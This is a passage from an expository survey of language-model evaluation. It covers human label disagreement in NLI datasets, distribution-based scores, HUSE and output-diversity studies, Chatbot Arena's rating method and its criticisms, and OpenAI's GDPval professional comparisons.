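Each N is a bell curve with its own center μ and width σ, and w is the share of ratings that curve accounts for. Extra curves can fit chance patterns, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and checked which version predicted them better.

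Most pairs needed only one curve. In 20% of pairs, a second curve had a weight above 0.2. The extra curves generally improved the predictions for the ten held-out ratings, so the groups of raters they described were not an accident of who answered. In one disputed pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. The 20% is a rough figure, though, because ratings that pile up at one end of the slider may need a second curve even when everyone agrees.

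Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagree because they imagine different contexts for an isolated sentence. They made new pairs by replacing one word in a Wikipedia sentence with a related word. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the whole paragraph before the altered sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

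Long texts are tiring to read, which could increase the variance by itself. But tired raters should give scattered answers rather than form groups, and extra curves helped about twice as much for sentences and paragraphs as for single words. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who call the experiment exploratory, found no sign that more context would settle these disputes.

### One hundred labels per pair

Nie, who had also led the work on Adversarial NLI, went back to the ordinary three labels with Zhou and Bansal. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs, and also covers a related task with two options. They chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the original five labelers had agreed. Such pairs make up about 15% of the original sets, so ChaosNLI has a far larger share of disputed pairs than an ordinary test set.

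A study that measures disagreement shouldn't use the common method of identifying careless labelers by how often they disagree with everyone else. Nie and colleagues instead tested people on easy pairs that more than 95% of an earlier group had labeled the same way. They also mixed these pairs into the real work and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of them right. The screening rejected more than half of the applicants.

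The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These pairs make up about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from. The best models of the time scored about 90%, so doubtful labels could account for a large part of their errors.

Nie and colleagues then sorted the pairs by how much people agreed. The accuracy of models such as BERT and RoBERTa fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict the majority label when the vote is nearly tied. When the researchers gave a sample of the pairs to another 100 people, the second group's majority differed from the first's on 6% of SNLI pairs and 14% of MNLI pairs.

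### Scoring the whole distribution

An inference model gives each label a probability, and accuracy considers only which one is largest. The alternative is to compare all three probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. Let p be the human shares and q the model's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two match and infinite if the model gives no probability to a label that somebody chose. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

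JSD(p, q) = √( ½ · KL(p‖m) + ½ · KL(q‖m) )

Suppose that 60% of people choose entailment for a pair and 40% choose neutral, and three models answer as follows:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Accuracy | Distance from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | Correct | 0.40 |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | Correct | 0 |
| Model C | 40% | 60% | Wrong | 0.14 |

For Model A, the average m is 80% entailment and 20% neutral. The two KL terms are 0.105 and 0.223, and the square root of their mean is 0.40. Accuracy gives A and B the same score, and it ranks A above C even though C is much closer to what people think.

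The models of 2020 did badly by this measure. On the MNLI pairs, the distance between two groups of 100 people was 0.07. Giving every label a probability of one third produced a distance of 0.30, and all nine models Nie and colleagues tested did slightly worse. On the SNLI pairs, the models' distances were 0.22 to 0.24, which was better than the 0.38 from equal probabilities but well above the 0.06 between two groups of people. More accurate models were not necessarily closer to people. The large version of RoBERTa was 12 points more accurate than the much smaller DistilBERT on the MNLI pairs, but their distances were almost identical.

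This is unsurprising, since the models were trained on single labels, which don't show how people's answers were divided. A probability of 60% can mean either that 60% of people would choose the label or that the model estimates a 60% chance that the label is correct. A model can be uncertain about a difficult pair even when people are unanimous. The distance measures only how well the model's probabilities predict people's choices.

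Madaan and colleagues found some progress in the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models of 2024. Larger models were closer to the human distributions than smaller ones, but still much further from them than two groups of people were from each other. The researchers also read 40 of the largest Llama model's apparent errors on MNLI and found room for interpretation in every one. In one, the speaker says that annexing Cuba is possible but that "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people, but the reference answer was "contradiction".

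### Plank's case, and three objections

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers should keep such splits because they are information. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. It makes sense to expect a single answer when asking whether a photograph contains a bird, but often not when asking whether a comment is toxic. If a dataset stores only the majority's answer, models are trained and scored on that answer alone, and the other views are lost. Plank asks researchers to publish each person's label, with information about the annotators' backgrounds where possible, and to score models against the distribution of labels as well as the majority label.

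One objection is that a distribution of judgments describes only the group of people who were asked. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters were online workers in five English-speaking countries, and ChaosNLI's raters had shown that they agreed with others on easy pairs. Other groups might produce different distributions. Publishing raters' backgrounds shows whose views a dataset contains, but someone still has to decide whose views a model should predict.

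Measuring a distribution of labels also takes many raters. If a share p of the population would choose a label, the standard error of an estimate of p from n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 60/40 split, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five people and 5 points with 100. Nie and colleagues paid up to about 5 cents per label, so labeling 10,000 pairs 100 times each would cost up to about $50,000.

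Fewer raters may be enough for training. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a small model on different numbers of ChaosNLI labels per pair. About ten labels gave most of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but learning which pairs people disagree on took 20 to 50.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model should not imitate mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. At least a month after labeling the pairs, their four annotators judged all the explanations given for the labels, without being told who had written them. They no longer accepted 11% of their own. Removing those reduced the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. Keeping only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted reduced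 it to 1.28.

This procedure could remove mistaken labels from a distribution before anyone scores a model against it, but people also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction and later rejected that label, while two others found the label acceptable.

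### Predicting disagreement in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 competition, 15 teams tried to predict how people would label four datasets, including the VariErr pairs. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system had a 12% error rate when predicting individual annotators' labels on these pairs, compared with 35% for always giving the most common answer. Predicting individuals partly avoids the question of whose distribution to use. However, every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the result does not show that a system could predict new annotators' answers. The best systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which most datasets lack.

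Another team tied for first place at predicting the distribution for these pairs by having a language model write 128 explanations for each. The team assumed that explanations for different labels of an ambiguous pair would not follow from one another.

Reasoning before answering does not always help models predict how people will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason on problems that have one checkable answer. The tasks were detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and choosing between chatbot replies. On items that divided people, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons, while asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their predictions in 70%. Training on problems with a single answer may therefore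 make a model worse at recognizing when there are several. The study did not include inference tasks or any model from 2026.

How researchers obtain a model's distribution matters even more. Ni and colleagues compared asking a model what share of people would choose a label with having it answer ten times and counting the answers. Asking directly gave a closer match on the divisive items in 98% of comparisons. A poor score can therefore result from the method rather than from what the model has learned about people.

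Accuracy can barely change even when a model's uncertainty becomes a better guide to which pairs people dispute. In Kohli's experiment, training a small model on the full ChaosNLI distributions instead of majority labels raised its accuracy only from 76.9% to 77.8%, but raised the correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64. Lowering the model's confidence equally on every pair did not have this effect, because it did not separate disputed pairs from the rest.

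Disagreement between models may also help identify disputed items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators on a range of labeling tasks. In the studies where human labels were more reliable, the models' average agreement with a held-out human annotator fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another more on texts that divided people. Researchers who cannot collect 100 labels for every item could use disagreement between models to decide which items need more. They can also report results separately for unanimous and disputed items, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) does for models that grade longer answers.

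## HUSE: measuring the quality and variety of generated text together

Someone writing a headline or a joke has thousands of options, rather than the three available for labeling a sentence pair. No dataset can record how often people would choose each one, so researchers have usually compared each output with one or a few reference answers. The best-known measures count shared words. BLEU (2002) mainly measures the share of a machine translation's words and short phrases that also appear in a human translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE (2004) is a similar set of measures for summaries.

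Suppose the reference answer is "The meeting starts at noon". The correct reply "We begin at twelve o'clock" shares only the word "at" with the reference, while the wrong reply "The meeting starts at midnight" shares four of its five words.

### Using word overlap to save on human ratings

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, measured how often this happens. They had crowd workers judge 1,455 different answers that four systems gave to questions people had typed into a search engine. They then compared the judgments with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order.

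| Share of all answers | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 19.6% | 56.0% |
| Incorrect | 1.3% | 23.1% |

Answers with high scores were nearly always correct, but about three quarters of the correct answers scored below 0.5. One system correctly defined onomatopoeia as naming a thing by imitating its sound, but scored 0.23 because the reference answer used different words. The reference answers were also unreliable, as crowd workers accepted only 73.5% of them, 2 percentage points more than the best system's answers.

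Average ROUGE scores still rank the systems in roughly the right order, but developers can raise the average without improving the answers. Chaganty and colleagues cite a summarization contest in which systems' ROUGE scores rose to match those of human-written summaries, while human ratings of the systems' summaries hardly improved.

Human judgments avoid this bias, but they cost about 40 cents per answer. Chaganty and colleagues therefore used ROUGE and similar scores to reduce the number of judgments needed. If the outputs that people happen to rate have unusually high ROUGE scores, their average rating is probably a little too high as well, and the method lowers it:

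estimate = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ yᵢ − α · g(zᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the human rating of output zᵢ, and g is the automatic score, rescaled so that its average over all outputs is zero. The correction therefore adds no bias, even if the automatic score is poor. The factor α is the covariance between the human rating and the automatic score, so a score unrelated to human judgment gets no weight.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the automatic score and the average human judgment, and on γ, which is how much raters disagree about one output relative to how much the outputs differ in quality. The share of ratings still needed for the same precision is

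(1 − ρ² + γ) / (1 + γ)

For one of the question-answering systems, ρ was 0.31, and γ on this task was about 0.95. The formula gives 1.85 / 1.95, a saving of 5%. The saving is so small because the formula squares the correlation, and 0.31² is only about 0.10. Even a perfect automatic score would save only about half the ratings, because the raters would still disagree with each other.

Chaganty and colleagues cut costs by 7% to 13% across the tasks they tested. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same ratings and scores can guarantee a better result. Making the rating task clearer helped more. When workers corrected a summary instead of grading it from 1 to 3, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36, although the price per summary rose from about 15 to 40 cents.

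### What ratings and perplexity miss

Even unlimited human ratings would not measure variety. A model that copies good sentences from its training data, or gives everyone the same good reply, gets excellent ratings because each rater sees one output at a time.

Perplexity, the usual statistical measure of a language model, has the opposite weakness. It measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote:

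perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | earlier words) )

N is the number of words in the test text, and p is the probability the model assigns to each actual next word. A model that always assigns that word a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Lower perplexity is better. A model that can produce only a few sentences has a very high perplexity, because it assigns almost no probability to most human text.

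But perplexity barely rises when a model often produces bad output. If a good model is changed to produce gibberish half the time, the probability of every sensible sentence halves, which raises the perplexity of a 20-word sentence by a factor of 2^(1/20), or about 3.5%. Conversely, an otherwise perfect model has infinite perplexity if it cannot produce one sentence in the test set.

Researchers often computed perplexity for a version of a model that samples freely, but collected human ratings for a version that outputs only very probable text. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out that this makes one model look both varied and good when each version is only one of the two. They propose a single score, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation).

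### The ideal score, and why two numbers are enough

HUSE is based on a guessing game. A fair coin decides whether a sentence comes from a person or from the model, and a player who sees the sentence and its context guesses which. The ideal HUSE score is twice the error rate of the best possible player. It is 1 if the model writes exactly as people do, since no player can then beat chance, and 0 if the model and people never write the same thing.

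The best player has to know what the model tends to write. Suppose people respond to a greeting with four replies equally often, and a model always gives the first of them. A human judge sees nothing wrong with the model's reply and can only guess. A player who knows how often people and the model give each reply answers "model" for the first reply and "person" for the other three. This player is wrong only when a person gives the first reply, which is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of the time, so the ideal score, twice the error rate, is 0.25.

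In principle, the player could use anything about the sentence. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that only two numbers matter, the probability p_human(y | x) that a person writes sentence y in context x and the probability p_model(y | x) that the model does. Because the coin is fair, Bayes' rule gives

P(person | x, y) = p_human(y | x) / ( p_human(y | x) + p_model(y | x) )

The best guess is "person" whenever this probability is more than one half, which means p_human is larger than p_model. Once these two values are known, no other information about the sentence can improve the guess.

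Researchers can compute p_model for any model that reveals its probabilities, but nobody knows p_human. Hashimoto and colleagues replaced it with ratings of how typical a sentence seems. For sentences from the discussion site Reddit, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence really occurred there. The full procedure for headlines is:

1. Take 100 news stories with their human headlines, and have the model write a headline for each.
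2. Ask 20 crowd workers to rate how typical each of the 200 headlines is, and average their ratings.
3. Compute the logarithm of the probability the model gives each headline, and divide it by the headline's length.
4. Plot each headline as a point with these two values. For each point, guess "person" or "model" from the 16 nearest other points.
5. Multiply the share of wrong guesses by two.

These substitutes contain less information than the true probabilities, so the best guesses based on them can't be better than the best guesses based on the true probabilities. HUSE therefore tends to be higher than the ideal score, and a high HUSE does not establish that a model writes like people, though a low one is good evidence that it doesn't.

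### Better headlines, less variety

To separate quality from variety, Hashimoto and colleagues repeat the guessing with the typicality ratings alone. Twice that error rate is the quality score. Any further drop when the model's probabilities are added must come from something raters cannot see, which is the human sentences that the model would hardly ever write. This gives

variety = 1 + HUSE − quality

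They then changed the sampling temperature t, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. The model picks each word with a probability proportional to p^(1/t), where p is the word's original probability. At t = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At t = 0.7, a word that was twice as probable as another becomes 2.7 times as probable, so the model picks the most probable words more often.

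| | Quality | Variety | HUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headlines, t = 1 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines, t = 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Reddit replies, t = 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Reddit replies, t = 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Story endings, t = 1 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Story endings copied from similar stories | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Lowering the temperature to t = 0.7 reduced the variety score for headlines from 1 + 0.53 − 0.58 = 0.95 to 1 + 0.26 − 0.92 = 0.34. The headlines looked almost human at this temperature, and guesses from the ratings alone were wrong 46% of the time. Adding the model's probabilities reduced the error to 13%. For example, the model had an extremely low chance of writing the real headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office", because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a team's president and general manager.

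A newspaper might prefer the cooler model, since it needs only one good headline per story. Under HUSE, a model should be able to produce any headline a person might write. That standard makes more sense for conversation and fiction, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only quality.

The scores are also imprecise. With 200 sentences, chance alone can move a HUSE of about 0.5 by roughly 0.12 in either direction. That could explain the fall from 0.56 to 0.49 for Reddit replies, but not the fall from 0.53 to 0.26 for headlines.

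HUSE is hard to apply to today's chatbots for other reasons. Hashimoto and colleagues tested only single sentences. Few people could say how typical a page-long answer is, and nobody could check their ratings against real frequencies, because long answers almost never recur word for word. HUSE also requires the probability that the model assigns to human-written sentences, which companies often do not reveal. Each model and setting requires 4,000 ratings, and for headlines even 20 raters per sentence were too few for an accurate estimate.

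### Counting different answers

Later tests mostly don't use the model's probabilities and instead sample several answers to the same request. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) used 1,100 requests, such as "Tell me a riddle", and sampled ten answers to each request from each of 20 models. It counts two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names does not count as different. A small model trained on 1,000 human-labeled pairs decides this. It agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix.

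NoveltyBench also combines variety with quality. It imagines a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8. If uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 for a new answer and 0 for a repeat, the score for ten answers is

utility = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) · Σᵢ 0.8^(i−1) · newᵢ · uᵢ

A model that gives one perfect answer and then repeats it scores 2.2 out of 10.

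| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Claude's score is barely higher than that of the model that repeats itself. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but many were poor, so its utility was low. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the best car to get in 2023, all five GPT-4o answers they print recommended the same Toyota, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars. Such repetition becomes a problem when millions of people ask the same model, but it is not always a fault. Zhang and colleagues note that one person would also give the same recommendation every time.

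### Do different models give the same answers?

Switching to another model might not help much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and ran 100 of them on more than 70 models, 50 times each. They compared the answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with the same embedding have a similarity of 1.

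In 79% of model-request combinations, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, a plot of the metaphors showed two main groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

Any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so we should expect these numbers to exceed the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models and looked only at pairs that answered the same request with clearly different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of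 all same-request pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the metaphors fall into two groups. In the answers they reanalyzed, 90% used the river, only 3% involved weaving, and there were many rarer ideas. This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more original. Their stronger objection is that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of people might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

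### Comparisons with people

Other studies do have human answers, and most find that people's answers vary more than models' answers. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) reports that a group of models gave a much narrower range of answers on creativity tests than a group of people did. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open models with volunteers who answered the same 390 requests in 13 languages. The average similarity between answers was 0.86 when they came from the same model, 0.75 when they came from different models and 0.66 when they came from different people. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque.

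Each request had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were about four times as long. Davey and colleagues showed that length does not explain the repetition within one model, but did not check this for the comparison between models.

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, tested newer commercial models on short stories, phone slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. They divide a model's variety by people's variety on the same task:

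ratio = (1 − average similarity of model outputs) / (1 − average similarity of human outputs)

A ratio of 1 means the model's outputs vary as much as people's. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored below 1 on all three tasks. The lowest ratio was 0.18, for GPT-5.4's slogans. Applying the same formula to Davey and colleagues' averages gives about 0.42 for answers from one model and 0.73 for answers from different models.

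The apparent size of the gap depends on the measure. Claude's ratio for object uses was 0.31 with embeddings, but 0.72 when Azad and Baten grouped answers by the underlying idea and counted how often two answers fell in the same group. Embeddings also pick up similar phrasing, so they can make a model's ideas look more repetitive than they are.

The instructions matter at least as much. When Azad and Baten gave GPT-5.4 a different personality for different slogans, its ratio rose from 0.18 to 0.93, and such prompts helped in eight of nine cases. Zhang and colleagues found that telling a model to be original had little effect. But repeatedly asking for a different answer, with the earlier ones still in view, made the answers of three leading models of the time about as varied as those of the eight researchers. A low variety score under particular instructions therefore does not show that a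 model lacks other ideas.

### Are models becoming more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used embedding similarity to compare three years of model releases and found that the variety of their outputs had fallen significantly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend with embeddings, but not with most of its other measures.

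Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of content, wording and layout. The distance between different models' answers fell by 10% when measured with embeddings, but rose by 9.6% when measured by matching sentences. Sentence matching is probably the better guide to content, because it correlated more strongly with human raters' judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing (0.61, compared with 0.42 for embeddings).

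Individual models did become more repetitive. Of the 22 measures on which a model's similarity to itself changed significantly, 17 showed more repetition. Of the 21 significant changes in similarity between models, 14 were toward greater difference. Qiu and colleagues used mostly small models, whose sizes also changed from year to year, so the largest commercial models may have developed differently. For now, the evidence that each model repeats itself is much stronger than the evidence that models are converging.

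Variety also makes it harder to rate a single answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from automatic raters, including language models used as judges. The automatic scores matched the human averages less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Part of this is unavoidable, because correlations shrink when answers differ little in quality, and an average is less precise when the ratings vary more. But developers use such automatic scores to train new models, and Jiang and colleagues warn that this training may favor one good answer over others that people like just as much.

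## Chatbot Arena and expert comparisons

People who rate open-ended answers on a numerical scale often interpret the scale differently from one another. Chatbot Arena, a public website that Berkeley researchers launched in 2023, avoids this problem by having users choose only which of two answers they prefer. Its ranking of language models became the best known.

On the Chatbot Arena website, a visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models. After as many follow-up messages as they like, the visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and the site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024.

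### From votes to ratings

Simply counting wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each language model a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The 400 is a convention from chess ratings and only sets the size of a point. If A leads by 100 points, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of comparisons. A 200-point lead corresponds to 76% and a 400-point lead to 91%.

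Chatbot Arena computes the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared through their ratings even if voters have never compared them directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the method predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 50 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. A model can therefore rank first even if most of its answers are bad, as long as the other models' answers are worse.

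### One scale for different groups of voters

The method assumes that quality fits on a single scale and that the mix of voters and requests stays the same. If programmers prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, but other visitors prefer A only 35% of the time, then which model ranks higher depends on the share of votes that come from programmers.

| Share of votes from programmers | Votes for A | A's lead |
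| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 48.5% | −10 points |
| 40% | 53.0% | +21 points |

The leader changes even though the models and people's preferences stay the same. If each group's votes were rated separately, A would lead by 241 points among programmers and trail by 108 among everyone else, so the overall rating doesn't describe either group.

With three models, majority votes may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of voters rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same rating and predict that each has a 50% chance of beating either of the others.

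Models' strengths vary by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 on 30 requests per topic, using a language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on movie recommendations. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of about 585 and 23 points.

A single ranking therefore shows which model Arena's visitors prefer most often for their own requests. Chiang and colleagues expected those visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Arena also publishes separate rankings for some languages and types of task, which would be more informative for someone with different needs.

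The mix of requests has also changed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena retired before the change keeps a rating based on the old mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the order of the other three models changed when one was retired before the mix shifted. By their count, Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 models without announcing it.

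Voters have changed too, though this may matter less for the ranking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher, and later newcomers started out harsher than earlier ones. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share did not change in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. This supports Arena's decision to rank models by comparisons instead of asking whether each answer is good.

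### Length and formatting

People can vote for an answer because it looks thorough. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

Arena's researchers tried to correct for this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, counted each answer's length, headings, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, they calculated the relative difference between the two answers:

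z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

For length, 520 tokens (words or parts of words) against 500 gives a z of 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. They then added these differences to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))

Here β is a model's strength and γ measures how much a difference in style affects votes. If voters favor longer answers whichever model wrote them, γ accounts for that advantage, and the estimate of β falls for models that write long answers.

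Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

The correction can also remove advantages that come from better answers. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and more useful, and past votes alone are not enough to separate the effect of length from that of usefulness. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomized trials. Arena later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone.

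### Private testing and unequal data

Developers can also use Arena scores to choose which version of a model to release. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let companies test unreleased versions anonymously and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

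The best of many scores is partly luck, as it is with repeated tries on a held-out test. Cohere submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, but a company that can publish the higher score still benefits from luck. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

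New votes after the release gradually remove this error, which Arena calculates is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena also rejects a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers chose how much the versions' scores varied. That is a fair objection to the estimated size of the effect.

When a developer chooses the version that visitors like best, new votes do not remove the resulting advantage. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but this is a good defense only if visitors' votes reliably reflect what other users need. Users were puzzled when Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, because they did not find it that good. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on Arena may have been one that Meta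 had optimized for conversation, rather than the one available to users.

Companies also receive data from Arena, since every comparison sends a visitor's request to two models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models make up 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figures give a similar total, 38.6%, when they include the 29.7% assigned to models whose weights are public but which are not fully open source.

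To test whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. As the share of Arena data increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model on a set of Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena points out that a language model judged the win rates, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters. It still suggests that a developer can make a model do better on Arena's requests without making it more knowledgeable.

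In response to the criticism, Arena said it would mark retired models and state explicitly that any developer may test several versions. If a developer tests more than ten versions at once, Arena will label the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes.

Arena is now a company led by two of the researchers who built the site. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, and it now also measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out tasks as agents. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year. The customers probably include the developers Arena ranks, which would give it a financial reason to keep them happy.

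### GDPval: professionals judge finished work

OpenAI's GDPval also uses blind comparisons, but the judges are professionals who study the work at length. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. A comparison works like this:

1. A professional writes a task based on their own work, supplies any files it requires and produces the finished document, spreadsheet or other product. The work takes an average of seven hours.
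2. A model receives the same request and files.
3. Another professional in the same occupation ranks the two products without being told who made them.

The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. An equally good professional would therefore score above 50%, for example 55% if 10% of comparisons were ties.

The researchers tested models on 220 of the tasks, with nine comparisons per task. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model could require about 2,000 hours of professional work. Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, but the researchers do not consider it a full substitute for human graders.

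Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists 84.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI did not include a GDPval score in its announcement of the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

These scores do not mean that a model could do 84.9% of a professional's job. Each task comes with full instructions, and the model cannot ask a client or colleague what they want. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context. The blinding was also imperfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

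Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that many tasks do not justify paying for the strongest models, and their benchmark focuses on fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. It is better for following the most advanced uses of AI, while GDPval covers a wider range of ordinary office work.

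### First impressions, expert judgment and usefulness

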